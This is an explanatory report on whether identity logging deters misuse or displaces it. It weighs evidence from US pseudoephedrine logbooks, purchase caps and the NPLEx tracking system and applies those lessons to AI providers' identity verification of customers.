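# Does identity logging deter misuse of AI or spread it across accounts?

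## How identity logging could deter misuse or move it elsewhere

Identity logging means checking who a customer is and keeping a record that links that person to each purchase or request. Banks do it under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify customers' identities and assess risk before and during service. Pharmacies in the United States have done it since the mid-2000s for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be converted into methamphetamine. AI companies now do it for some of their customers, and several proposals would require the cloud firms that rent out computing power to do it too. One of these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), argues that tying access to verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records "creates a transparent, traceable system that deters misuse". Researchers can measure whether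 identity logging deters misuse, and those who study drugs have had about twenty years to do so.

US pharmacies keep medicine containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. To buy it, a customer shows a photo ID, writes their name, address, and the date and time in a logbook, and signs. The seller checks the entries and adds the product and quantity. The store must keep the customer's details for at least two years, according to the FDA notice *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine*. Federal law also sets a purchase cap for each identity of 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

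A programmer who wants to use a model that OpenAI reserves for verified customers must follow the rules in its *API Organization Verification*, which require a photograph of an original government ID and, if the company asks, a selfie. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, and a business may have to describe how it plans to use OpenAI's products. Once verified, the programmer can send perhaps thousands of requests an hour from a script, and the provider can keep a request log, a record of the account's requests and the model's responses. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that this is very different from checking the few large customers who rent computers to train a model, because requests are small, very numerous and often generated by programs. Unlike a pharmacist, who sees the buyer of every box, an AI provider sees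 the user's face at most once and afterwards only the account.

### The four parts of identity logging

Rules of this kind usually combine an identity check, a record of the transaction, a cap on the amount, and vetting, which means checking whether the customer has a good reason for the transaction. A rule can include any one of these without the others.

An identity check alone does not record what the customer did. It can still keep out people the seller has already excluded, and it makes a ban harder to evade, since a person with one passport cannot simply sign up again. It also lets a seller respond to the same request differently depending on who makes it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, gives the example of a genuine security firm and an unknown entity in North Korea both asking for help finding weaknesses in a bank's systems.

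Police can consult a sales record after a purchase, but the record doesn't stop anyone at the counter. An Iowa officer told GAO that investigators used sales records to estimate how much medicine a suspect had diverted and to work out which shops' video footage would confirm the buyer's identity. If shops don't check identity, though, the record just lists whatever names customers chose to give.

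A shop can limit each visit to two boxes of medicine without verifying identities or sharing records, but the buyer can then go to another shop. To limit how much each person buys, sellers need verified identities and a shared record of purchases. US states have built linked databases of two kinds. A stop-sale system refuses a purchase above the cap at the counter, while a lead-generating system allows the purchase and shows the excess to police. The choice involves a trade-off. Officers in Indiana and Tennessee told GAO that after their states moved to stop-sale systems, people who diverted medicine stood out less in the data because the system kept them from exceeding the cap.

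Vetting examines a customer's purpose. Oregon and Mississippi, for instance, adopted prescription rules for pseudoephedrine, under which a health care provider decided whether the patient should have the drug and there was no set limit on the amount. BlueDot Impact describes an AI counterpart in which the AI company asks customers for their intended use and for evidence that they handle high-risk capabilities responsibly. If ten people each buy a lawful amount and pool it, a practice that police call smurfing, all ten are ordinary customers under a cap. Vetting can catch them because the organiser has to find ten people who can each give a believable reason.

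### Deterrence and displacement

Misuse is deterred when a person decides against it because they fear being identified or decide it isn't worth the trouble. That fear depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty that follows. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the consequences. *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary from the US Justice Department's research institute, the NIJ, draws on Nagin's work and adds that harsher punishment does little to deter crime. These findings favour identity logging in principle, because it acts on the chance of getting caught, but in practice it can deter misusers only if they believe that somebody reads the log.

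Displacement is misuse that continues by another route. Misusers can use other identities, such as by recruiting smurfs. They can switch suppliers, to a trafficker who imports the finished drug or to an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing who uses it. Or they can switch to a method that doesn't need the controlled product. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, describes similar options for drug makers who lose access to a precursor. They can leave the business, find another method or less controlled chemicals, or smuggle or steal the same chemicals. Giommoni expects at least a temporary disruption while they adapt.

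Criminologists also distinguish displacement from replacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police, uses "displacement" only for offenders who change their behavior to keep offending. If a home cook quits and a trafficking group takes over the customers, the guide calls that replacement. Market-wide figures such as purity or hospital admissions cannot separate the two, and the difference matters little to people affected by the drug. Even when displacement occurs, it does not have to cancel a rule's benefit. In the guide's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 appear in another, a net fall of 50.

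Crime prevention displaces offenders less often than many people assume, according to the evidence collected in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, which had checked for displacement or its opposite 572 times. They found displacement in 26% of those checks. In another 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A later review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found some displacement in a higher proportion, 38 of 69 studies published up to March 2021. The gap may be partly because CREST counted studies rather than individual checks, so a study that checked for displacement in several ways was included in the 38 if any of those checks found it.

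The nearest precedent for identity logging in this literature comes from Sweden, where cheque fraud fell greatly after new identification procedures were introduced. Researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes. Drug makers may not behave the same way. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that addicted offenders and career criminals tend to move to other places or crimes, whereas casual offenders tend to give up, and that people move more readily when a familiar alternative is nearby. It also warns that offenders may move to places or crimes on which nobody collects data, so the 26% displacement figure may be too low.

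### What a falling count can hide

A count of drug laboratories, account bans or blocked sales covers only one route, so it misses misuse that moves to another. The standard American measure is the lab incident, a police report of a drug laboratory, a dumpsite, or drug-making chemicals or glassware. Lab incidents fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, after the states and then the federal government restricted cold medicine. Yet GAO cites Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimates that attribute about 80% of the methamphetamine consumed in the country to Mexican trafficking organisations, so closing every small home laboratory would have left most of the supply in place. Giommoni reviewed twelve studies of precursor rules led by James Cunningham and reports that the four federal rules on retail sales had little or no effect on indicators of methamphetamine use.

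The count also gives every incident the same weight, although a small laboratory makes less than two ounces of the drug and the largest can make more than ten pounds in a day. Changes in reporting can also affect the count. Reported incidents dropped from more than 15,000 in 2010 to 13,530 in 2011, but police had to report an incident only when DEA money paid for the cleanup, and no such money was available from February to September 2011. GAO judged that the 2011 figure was probably too low.

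Price and purity are better guides to supply, because a rule that makes a drug scarce should raise its price. The Tennessee Comptroller (2014) reports the DEA's assessment that in 2013 methamphetamine purity was up, prices were down and border seizures had grown, while the agency expected large-scale domestic production to keep shrinking. These are signs that the market was well supplied, but from a different source. Even measures taken from drug users can disagree, so an evaluation that relies on only one can mislead. After Mexico cut pseudoephedrine imports in late 2005, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 11% in Texas and 12% in Mexico, but the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year or month did not change. Giommoni suggests that part of the explanation may be a weaker product, which would do less harm per dose without reducing the number of users.

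Evasion can be common even when a tracking system blocks few sales. In 2012 police in Tennessee uncovered a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months, and the tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Counts of banned AI accounts can also mislead. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts in one quarter and 500 in the next, it may have deterred half of its misusers, but it may equally have lost them to an open-weight model or stopped detecting them. If one misuser goes from one account to ten, bans can rise tenfold with no increase in the number of misusers.

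### A simple model of the misuser's choice

A little arithmetic shows when each outcome should follow. Suppose a misuser needs a quantity *Q*, in grams or in requests, and the cap allows *q* per identity. The misuser then needs *n* = *Q*/*q* identities, rounded up. Each identity costs *c* to obtain and carries a probability *p* of a penalty *F*, so the expected penalty per identity is *pF*. The total cost of the logged route, *L*, is

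*L* = *n*(*c* + *pF*).

Let *S* be the cost of getting the same thing from another supplier, and *V* what the misuse is worth to the misuser. A misuser who weighs these costs chooses the option with the lower cost, *L* or *S*, if that cost is below *V*, and gives up if both are above *V*. Switching methods works like switching suppliers, with its own cost in place of *S*.

These numbers are invented, although police have recorded real prices for pooled cold medicine. If *Q* = 90 and *q* = 9, the misuser needs ten identities. Suppose each identity costs $30 to obtain and carries a 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty. The expected penalty is then $50 per identity, which brings the total to $80 per identity and $800 for the logged route.

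| Logged route (*L*) | Other supplier (*S*) | Value of misuse (*V*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $1,000 | $900 | Misuse spreads over ten identities |
| $800 | $600 | $900 | Misuse moves to the other supplier |
| $800 | $600 | $500 | Misuse is not worth the cost: deterrence |

When the other supplier charges $1,000, small changes to the rule can deter a misuser who values the result at $900. Raising the chance of a penalty from 1% to 1.2% increases the cost of the logged route to $900, which wipes out the gain. Halving the cap doubles the number of identities needed and raises the cost to $1,600. When the other supplier charges $600, neither change affects this misuser, who has already switched to that supplier. Even a very strict log cannot deter anyone for whom the misuse is worth more than the other supplier's price, *S*. Because people value the misuse differently, one rule will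 normally deter some and displace others. For AI, the outcome depends heavily on whether the misuse takes a handful of requests or millions.

In the formula, doubling either the chance of getting caught (*p*) or the penalty (*F*) adds $500 to the cost. Nagin's conclusion implies that doubling the chance would deter more than doubling the penalty. The formula also assumes that one person bears the whole expected penalty. An organiser who recruits ten buyers passes much of the risk to them and pays for it only through any higher fee they demand, which belongs in *c*.

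The model also leaves out investigation after the event. It gives each identity a fixed risk, but good records let police trace one buyer to the next. A Tennessee task force put a watch on one suspect in the sales database, received an e-mail when that person bought medicine, and found that the suspect had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. Where investigators can follow such links, twenty identities may carry far more than twice the risk of ten. False IDs weaken this effect. GAO found that prosecutors who distrust the names in a database want eyewitnesses before they file charges, which makes each case slow and expensive.

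The model also assumes that evasion stays equally difficult, although misusers learn. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that even highly motivated offenders need time to find new places and master new techniques, so crime may dip at first regardless of what happens later. US methamphetamine lab incidents more than doubled between 2007 and 2010, which officials blamed mainly on smurfing and a simpler production method. An evaluation that ended in 2007 would have missed this rise and made the earlier success look lasting.

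The formula leaves out honest customers, who make up nearly all of the people a rule affects. The FDA notice confirms that people with chronic sinus trouble face the same cap as everyone else. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* includes blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults among the reasons a check can fail. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a result, although customers who fail keep the access they already had. BlueDot Impact raises a privacy concern about attaching a verified name to conversations that some people treat as therapy. A company can limit these burdens by checking fewer people. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the ID requirement due in July 2026 applied only to a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged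 but not banned. Giommoni notes that researchers still need to study the side effects of precursor rules on lawful trade.

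## Identity checks and paper logbooks for cold medicine in the United States

Between January 2004 and early 2006, 35 US states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. All of them capped the amount a customer could buy and regulated where shops kept the products. Thirty required identification and 24 required a logbook of buyers, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, signed in March 2006, extended these restrictions to the whole country. Its purchase caps took effect in April 2006, and its rules on identification, logbooks and secure storage followed in September.

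Most state laws set the same caps that federal law still uses, though a few states allowed only 7.5 grams in 30 days instead of 9. Many early laws were looser. McBride, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2008), in *The Relationship between State Methamphetamine Precursor Laws and Trends in Small Toxic Lab Seizures*, found that 29 states limited how much pseudoephedrine a customer could buy as of 1 October 2005, but only 17 of them attached a time period to the limit. In the others, a customer who had bought the maximum could lawfully come back for more. Only 21 states had named an agency to enforce their precursor laws.

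Legislators targeted small retail purchases of cold medicine because earlier controls had pushed illegal drug makers towards them. Federal laws passed between 1988 and 2000 covered bulk chemicals first and then larger sales of finished medicines. Dobkin's team writes that after each law, drug makers switched to whatever products remained unregulated, and that by the early 2000s many small laboratories depended on ordinary packets of cold medicine.

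### Why separate logbooks could not enforce a cap

Enforcing a 30-day cap requires a record of what the customer has already bought, but a paper logbook covers only one shop's sales. A pharmacist could search a month of handwritten entries for a customer's name, but could not see the logbooks at other shops. A cap of 9 grams a month therefore worked like a cap of 9*m* grams for a buyer who could reach *m* shops.

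In the invented example from the previous section, a misuser who needs 90 grams must find ten identities at a total cost of $800. If ten shops keep separate paper logbooks, one identity is enough, and the cost drops to $80 plus the time spent driving between shops. Most states did not yet have the linked databases that prevent this.

The buyer still left a name and signature in every logbook, so the books could help an investigation, but only if police had time to collect them and add up the entries. Dobkin and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that some police departments visited the homes of people whose names kept appearing.

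State borders created a similar gap. Officials, pharmacists and health workers in five states told McBride's research team that differences between neighbouring states' laws were a major barrier, because makers could easily buy supplies in the next state. In the 2014 version of their study, Dobkin and colleagues also found evidence that makers obtained precursors from neighbouring states without laws, though the makers do not appear to have systematically moved their laboratories there.

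### Fewer laboratories, but no measurable fall in use

The number of laboratories that police found was already falling before most states acted, so simply comparing the years before and after would overstate the laws' effect. Dobkin and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that have just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that have not.

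Suppose, to take invented numbers, that laboratories fall from 20 a month to 12 in a state with a new law, and from 20 to 17 in states without one. The first state's fall is 8, but 3 of those would probably have disappeared anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is 5. Dobkin's team made this comparison for all 50 states and the District of Columbia, month by month from January 2002 to March 2008, with the equation

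*Y*(*s*,*t*) = *β* × *Law*(*s*,*t*) + *α*(*s*) + *γ*(*t*) + error.

Here *Y* is the outcome in state *s* and month *t*, such as the number of laboratories found. *Law* is 0 before the state's rules begin and 1 afterwards. The term *α* accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California always having more laboratories than Vermont, and *γ* accounts for anything that affects every state in the same month. The coefficient *β* is the effect of the law. Most versions of the equation also include a separate trend for each state.

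The method fails if states passed laws just as their laboratory numbers were about to fall for some other reason. The researchers plotted the estimates for each of the 12 months before a law and found no sign of an earlier downward trend. The evidence is strongest for the first year or two, because the federal caps applied everywhere from April 2006 and left no state without a law for comparison.

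The following estimates come from the version in which each state has its own steady trend.

| Outcome | Average before the law | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories found per state per month | 13.94 | −5.05 (36% fewer) |
| Price of methamphetamine per gram | $49.13 | +$2.19, not statistically significant |
| Purity | 56.6% | +4.5 points, weak evidence of a rise |
| Workplace drug tests positive for amphetamine | 0.365% | −0.01 points, not significant |
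| Hospital admissions with a positive amphetamine test | 0.67% | +0.08 points, not significant |
| Arrests for selling non-narcotic drugs, per 10,000 people a year | 1.75 | +0.01, not significant |
| Arrests for possessing them, per 10,000 people a year | 8.41 | −0.31, not significant |

The fall in the number of laboratories is well supported. The 36% estimate is the lowest of four the researchers obtained using different controls, and the other three are close to 50%. Laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and those making two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The estimated fall for larger ones was 22%, which could be due to chance. Because the biggest laboratories make far more of the drug, the team estimated that total domestic production fell by only about 25%. If the laws had no effect on the larger laboratories, the estimated fall in production would be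 17%.

Police find only some laboratories, and a logbook may help them find more. In an example from Dobkin and colleagues, laws cut the number of working laboratories by 50% but raise each one's chance of discovery by 10%, so the number discovered falls by only 45%. If logbooks did give police useful leads, the true fall in working laboratories was larger than the measured 36%.

The researchers used drug tests to measure use because surveys were too small and infrequent to track each state monthly. Across states, the results of both kinds of test closely matched survey estimates of how many people used the drug. The workplace estimate rules out a fall in positive tests of much more than a tenth. The hospital and arrest figures are less informative, and the possession estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of nearly a fifth. A urine test also detects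 any use within the previous three to five days, so it would largely miss a reduction in the amount people took if they kept using the drug.

Large pharmacy and supermarket chains had also planned to adopt the restrictions nationwide around August 2005, including in states without laws. If they did, the comparison states were partly restricted too, and the comparison would understate the laws' effect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the 22 states that had acted before that date. The number of laboratories fell by 41% to 47%, and use and arrests again did not change significantly.

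### What logging itself contributed

The 36% fall followed a package of rules, and Dobkin's team could not isolate the effect of identity logging. States that required identification nearly always required a logbook too (a correlation of 0.97), and caps were also closely correlated with logbooks (0.88). The researchers therefore dated each law from whichever part began first, and caps typically came early. Eleven of the 35 states had no logbook rule until the federal one took effect in September 2006, so some of the measured effect comes from states where shops did not have to record buyers' names.

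McBride and colleagues tried to separate the effects of quantity limits from those of controls at the counter. They studied 39,923 laboratory incidents in 32 states from 2004 to 2006, counted twice a month, and left out the largest laboratories. Quantity limits were the most consistent predictor of fewer laboratories. States with only quantity limits had fewer laboratories than states with neither measure, whether the limits applied to ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. For pseudoephedrine, combining the two measures also predicted fewer laboratories.

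This study cannot isolate the effect of identity checks either. McBride's team counted a state as having "clerk intervention" if it required identification, a signature or sale from behind the counter, or if it banned sales to minors. A state that only moved the boxes behind the counter therefore counted the same as one that checked and recorded every buyer. Clerk intervention without a quantity limit made up 5% or less of the observations, so the data could hardly show whether it worked alone.

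The federal Act offers a better test because its caps took effect five months before its identity rules. Seven states, including New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, had none of the state policies that McBride's team studied. In those states, the number of laboratories fell significantly after the federal caps began in April 2006, but not after the identification, logbook and storage rules began in September. This suggests that the caps did more than the logging. The evidence is weak, however, because the seven states had few laboratories and the data stopped at the end of 2006, about three months after the identity rules started. The researchers also dropped any half-month in which a state reported no laboratories, about 13% of the total, which excluded the periods when a successful rule would show most clearly. In Arkansas and California, whose own laws did not change during the study, the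 number of laboratories fell after both federal steps.

Purchase caps helped even though paper logbooks could not enforce them across shops, most likely because the caps made collecting the medicine slow. Someone who could once buy a large amount in a single visit now had to go from shop to shop and, where the law required it, show identification and sign each time. Storage behind the counter also prevented theft. These effects did not depend on anyone reading the logbook, although the fear that somebody might read it could have added to them.

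McBride's team found that, after accounting for the other rules, states that made an illegal purchase a crime had no fewer methamphetamine laboratories than states that did not. This fits Nagin's conclusion that the severity of punishment deters less than the certainty of being caught.

Later research has not settled what each component of a precursor law contributes. In their systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) note that nearly all studies treat such a law as a single action. They call for research on whether the effect comes from the record of transactions, police access to it or some combination of measures.

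### The move to imported methamphetamine

One possible explanation for the lack of any visible change in use is that domestic laboratories supplied too little of the market for their decline to matter. Dobkin and colleagues cite a DEA estimate that laboratories with a capacity below ten pounds supplied 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in 2004. A 25% cut in these laboratories' output would remove roughly 9% of the national supply, or only 5% if their share was 20%, as other estimates suggested. The drug tests could easily have missed a fall in use of that size.

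The other explanation, which several indicators supported, is that imports replaced what domestic laboratories had made. In one estimate from Dobkin's paper, large laboratories, mainly in Mexico, supplied 80% of methamphetamine some time before the state laws, 65% just before them and 80% again afterwards. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized by US authorities at the southwest border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

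*Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) provides more direct evidence that the laws caused suppliers to switch to methamphetamine made in Mexico. According to a summary by Giommoni and colleagues, imports rose from about 60% of the market to 75–85% in the areas nearest the border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest from it.

By a rough calculation, these shifts are too large to come from the loss of domestic laboratories alone. Far from the border, the import share would have risen from 40% to only about 47% if domestic output had fallen by Dobkin's 25% and imports had stayed the same. The share rose to at least 60%, which means that imports grew by half or more if total consumption did not change.

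The two research teams disagree about the laws' effect on the price of methamphetamine. Freylejer and Orr estimate that the laws raised it by 30% to 35% near the border and 40% to 55% far away. The controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114% to 190%, but the switch to imports removed 62% to 83% of the effect on price. The 2025 review describes the remaining increase as minimal, but it is small only compared with the increase that would have occurred without that switch. Dobkin's team found no significant change in price. Their main estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 16%, which rules out even the lower end of Freylejer and Orr's range.

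The studies may disagree partly because price increases spread between states. Dobkin's method removes any change that occurs in every state at once, so if higher methamphetamine prices in states with laws also raised prices in states without them, the estimate would miss part of the effect. The price data are also sparse because they come from law enforcement purchases, and many smaller states had months with none. A 40% price rise should have led some people to use less. Still, both teams conclude that supply from elsewhere replaced much of the lost production, and the shift in import shares is hard to explain otherwise.

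Much of this would count as replacement under the guide to displacement described in the previous section, because the people who stopped cooking at home were mostly not the traffickers who increased their shipments from Mexico. The trouble or risk of buying enough medicine may well have deterred some home cooks, while their customers, and perhaps the cooks themselves, bought the imported drug.

Oklahoma's experience fits this account. After the state restricted sales in 2004, the share of emergency department urine tests that were positive for methamphetamine rose by between 14% and 19%, according to a 2007 study by Brandenburg and colleagues that the 2025 review includes. Positive tests for cannabis, cocaine, opiates and two kinds of sedative did not change. The study had no comparison state, so it cannot show that the law caused the rise, and use may already have been growing. But the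 results make a large fall in use among these patients unlikely.

Retail limits had produced a similar pattern before. In *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011) studied a federal law and a stricter California law, both from 2000. Some of their results suggested that domestic production had fallen, but others showed lower prices, higher purity and more treatment episodes. Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine in the United States was by then cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s.

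Laboratory counts and supply have also moved in opposite directions worldwide. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN drug agency's 2026 data, reports that global methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024 while the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94%. The quantity of precursors that authorities intercepted fell by 85%. UNODC attributes the declines partly to producers working at a larger scale and moving to countries with weaker controls. Another reason is that the definition of "laboratory" now excludes related sites for storage, packaging and dumping chemicals. Seizures are an imperfect measure of supply, since they also rise when police search harder, but a tripling would be difficult to explain if the market were shrinking.

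### Effects on other crime

If the laws had reduced heavy methamphetamine use, they might also have reduced thefts and assaults by users. Early versions of work by the economist Rocco d'Este reported such a fall in crime. *Drugs and Crime in the US* (2015), a preliminary draft, estimated that property and violent crime fell by 8% to 16%. A later draft, *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy*, estimated a fall of about 10% and attributed it to a 30% to 35% decline in methamphetamine use.

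d'Este's published paper, *Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy* (2021), reversed the earlier result, finding that the restrictions increased property and violent crime by around 3% to 4% for up to seven months. The evidence was stronger in counties where laboratories had operated before. Giommoni and colleagues also report increases after the state laws, of 3.7% in larceny, 3.2% in burglary and 2.7% in aggravated assault. The paper suggests that a measure with a limited effect on supply and none on demand could provoke crime.

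Anyone citing this work should therefore use the published increase, but cautiously, because a result that changes sign between versions probably depends heavily on the choice of method. The large fall reported in the drafts was hard to reconcile with other evidence. It would have required a drop in use that Dobkin's workplace tests would almost certainly have detected, and a much greater disruption of the market in 1995 did not substantially reduce property or violent crime.

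### Controls on shops compared with controls on wholesalers

The 1995 disruption followed government action against suppliers that diverted large quantities of precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamine fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The higher price lasted only four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months. Price, purity and hospital data can reveal a real shortage, which makes it more convincing that there was none after the retail laws.

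In their 2025 review, Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, that met their standards for design. The studies covered 37 interventions, most of them in the United States and aimed at methamphetamine, and the reviewers judged 14 effective.

| Where the control applied | Interventions | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
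| Closure of a company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The gap between wholesale and retail rules is probably wider than these counts suggest, because the reviewers counted a rule as effective if it reduced laboratories, even when drug use did not change. Several retail rules counted as effective on this basis. Laboratory seizures fell by 47% after Oregon tightened its store rules in 2005 and by 63% after Mississippi introduced store rules the same year. The reviewers conclude that North American retail rules disrupted small-scale production without affecting price or purity more broadly, but this is hard to reconcile with Freylejer and Orr's price estimates. In Australia, similar rules coincided with changes in treatment admissions.

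Some of the wholesale rules also relied on records. The federal Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in 1989, required wholesalers to record their sales of listed chemicals and let law enforcement examine the records. Afterwards, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 35%, and the price of heroin, whose production also depends on a chemical the Act covered, rose by 93%. Record-keeping can therefore accompany a reduction in supply when it covers a few large transactions on which major producers depend. Cold medicine logbooks covered very many small sales, nearly all to people with colds, while the biggest producers got their chemicals elsewhere.

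Giommoni and colleagues give three reasons why precursor controls failed. Some controls covered chemicals that drug makers were not using. Others affected only small producers, which Giommoni and colleagues consider the main reason the retail laws had weak results. In the remaining cases, suppliers adapted. For example, traffickers in the Czech Republic obtained precursors from neighbouring countries with weaker rules. Methamphetamine makers adapt especially easily because they can relocate and change their sources, whereas controls on heroin and cocaine chemicals have tended to work for longer.

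The federal Act of 2006 probably reduced the number of small laboratories in places where cold medicine had been easy to buy, with no demonstrated effect on drug use. The review classes the Act as ineffective, but its evidence on laboratories comes from Oregon and Mississippi, where the federal requirements added little because both states already had their own store rules. In McBride's seven states without such laws, the number of laboratories fell after the federal caps.

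That reduction had value even if Americans took as much methamphetamine as before. Small laboratories expose children and neighbours to toxic fumes, fires and contaminated soil, and local governments pay for the cleanup. Dobkin and colleagues therefore count fewer laboratories as a success. They also point out that the laws burdened shops and ordinary customers in a way that earlier federal controls had not, and that nobody had yet fully measured this burden.

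None of the 26 studies examined in depth how strictly authorities enforced the rules, so researchers cannot tell whether a logbook that police read every week would have been a stronger deterrent than one they rarely opened.

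## Real-time tracking of cold medicine sales in the United States

Electronic tracking closes the main gap in paper logbooks by sending every shop's sales to a shared database. The largest such system is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which blocks sales that would exceed the legal limit. Kentucky first tried the software behind it in 2008, and 17 states were using the exchange by the end of 2012. Equifax, which now runs it, reports on its *NPLEx* page that 38 states have adopted it to comply with their precursor laws, that New York and California use it voluntarily, and that it tracks about 80% of US pseudoephedrine sales. NPLEx offers the most direct test of whether identity logging reduces misuse because it combines an identity check, a shared record and an enforced cap.

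### How the exchange checks a sale

The clerk scans the customer's driving licence or other accepted ID. The exchange adds the new purchase to that identity's recent purchases at any participating shop in any participating state, and compares the total with the federal and state caps. If the total is within the caps, the sale goes ahead and the database keeps the buyer's name and address, the date and the number of grams. If not, the clerk immediately receives a message recommending that the shop refuse the sale. According to *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016), a clerk who feels in danger can override the refusal, and the exchange then notifies the police.

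Under the federal cap, a customer who buys 3.6 grams in one state on Monday and 3.6 grams in another on Wednesday can buy only 1.8 grams more in the next 30 days, however many shops they try. The exchange can also block sales to people below the minimum age and, in states that keep a register of methamphetamine offenders, to anyone on the register.

The medicine's manufacturers fund NPLEx through their trade association, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA). States get it free if they pass a law requiring shops to track sales electronically and refuse those above the cap. GAO warned that this funding might not last. The manufacturers benefit if tracking appears to work, because CHPA promotes it as the alternative to requiring prescriptions, which would end over-the-counter sales. Freeman and colleagues report that CHPA hired a campaign firm to help defeat prescription bills.

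Police search the exchange through a website. They can look up one person's purchases and refused attempts, list a pharmacy's transactions, or request an alert when a suspect makes a purchase. About 38,000 retailers and 6,591 police users had access in 2016, and Equifax now also offers tools for spotting groups of linked buyers. But some officers in the four tracking states where GAO conducted interviews did not use the exchange to find suspects. They found them through informants, hotlines and traffic stops, then checked the sales records for evidence. Buyers in those places had less reason to fear the exchange than if police had searched it for suspects.

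### What a blocked sale means

In 2011 the exchange recorded 15,479,147 purchases in 11 states and blocked 435,406 others, about 2.7% of all attempts, or 3.5% by weight. Supporters of the system often count blocked sales as diversion prevented. For example, PR Newswire's *Tennessee's Stop-Sale System Achieves Significant Results In Battle Against Meth* (2014) includes a statement that seven months of blocks in Tennessee kept more than 47,651 grams from potential diversion.

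Many blocked customers may have had nothing to do with methamphetamine. An allergy sufferer who comes back for more medicine a few days early can exceed the cap, as can a parent buying for a whole family. A block also doesn't necessarily stop a buyer who intends misuse, because that person can wait until the cap allows another purchase or send a friend, and the medicine still reaches the laboratory. A buyer who tries three shops adds three to the count of blocked sales. The count can also miss benefits, because people deterred by the ID check never try to buy.

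The share of blocked sales also depends on the cap. It rose to about 5% in 2015, probably because a few states had adopted tighter caps, according to Freeman and colleagues. The share is also a poor guide to changes in the number of laboratories. *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014), an analysis for the Tennessee Comptroller, compared the share of grams blocked in each state in 2012 with the change in lab incidents since 2010. Illinois, Michigan and Tennessee each blocked 2% to 3%, but incidents rose by 72% in Illinois and fell by 31% in Michigan and 20% in Tennessee. Incidents fell by 58% in Alabama, which blocked 6%, and rose by 35% in Indiana, which blocked 5%.

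### Laboratories in the first states to track sales

GAO examined the three states that had tracked sales longest. Oklahoma and Tennessee began in 2006, and Kentucky began in June 2008. From 2007 to 2011, lab incidents rose from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma, and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. GAO concluded that tracking helped enforce the sales caps but had not reduced lab incidents.

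This comparison alone cannot show that tracking failed, since incidents might have risen even faster without it. States that had not yet adopted tracking provide a rough check. The table below covers states with more than 500 incidents in 2010 or 2012. Freeman and colleagues collected the counts, and the dates for the later adopters come from Mattson. The table stops at 2010 because a shortage of cleanup money distorted the 2011 figures.

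| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 114 | 880 | 7.7 times |
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 310 | 1,359 | 4.4 times |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 603 | 2,153 | 3.6 times |
| Arkansas | 2006 | 380 | 824 | 2.2 times |
| Michigan | 2012 | 212 | 866 | 4.1 times |
| Alabama | 2011 | 249 | 719 | 2.9 times |
| Florida | 2011 | 186 | 526 | 2.8 times |
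| Ohio | Not by 2012 | 232 | 381 | 1.6 times |
| Missouri | 2011 | 1,292 | 1,979 | 1.5 times |

Incidents in the four tracking states together rose 3.7 times, compared with 2.1 times in the other five. This does not prove that tracking made matters worse, because states with a fast-growing problem had more reason to adopt it early. The states were also chosen by their later totals, which leaves out any state where tracking kept laboratories rare. Still, if tracking had greatly reduced incidents, some sign of it should appear in these figures, and none does.

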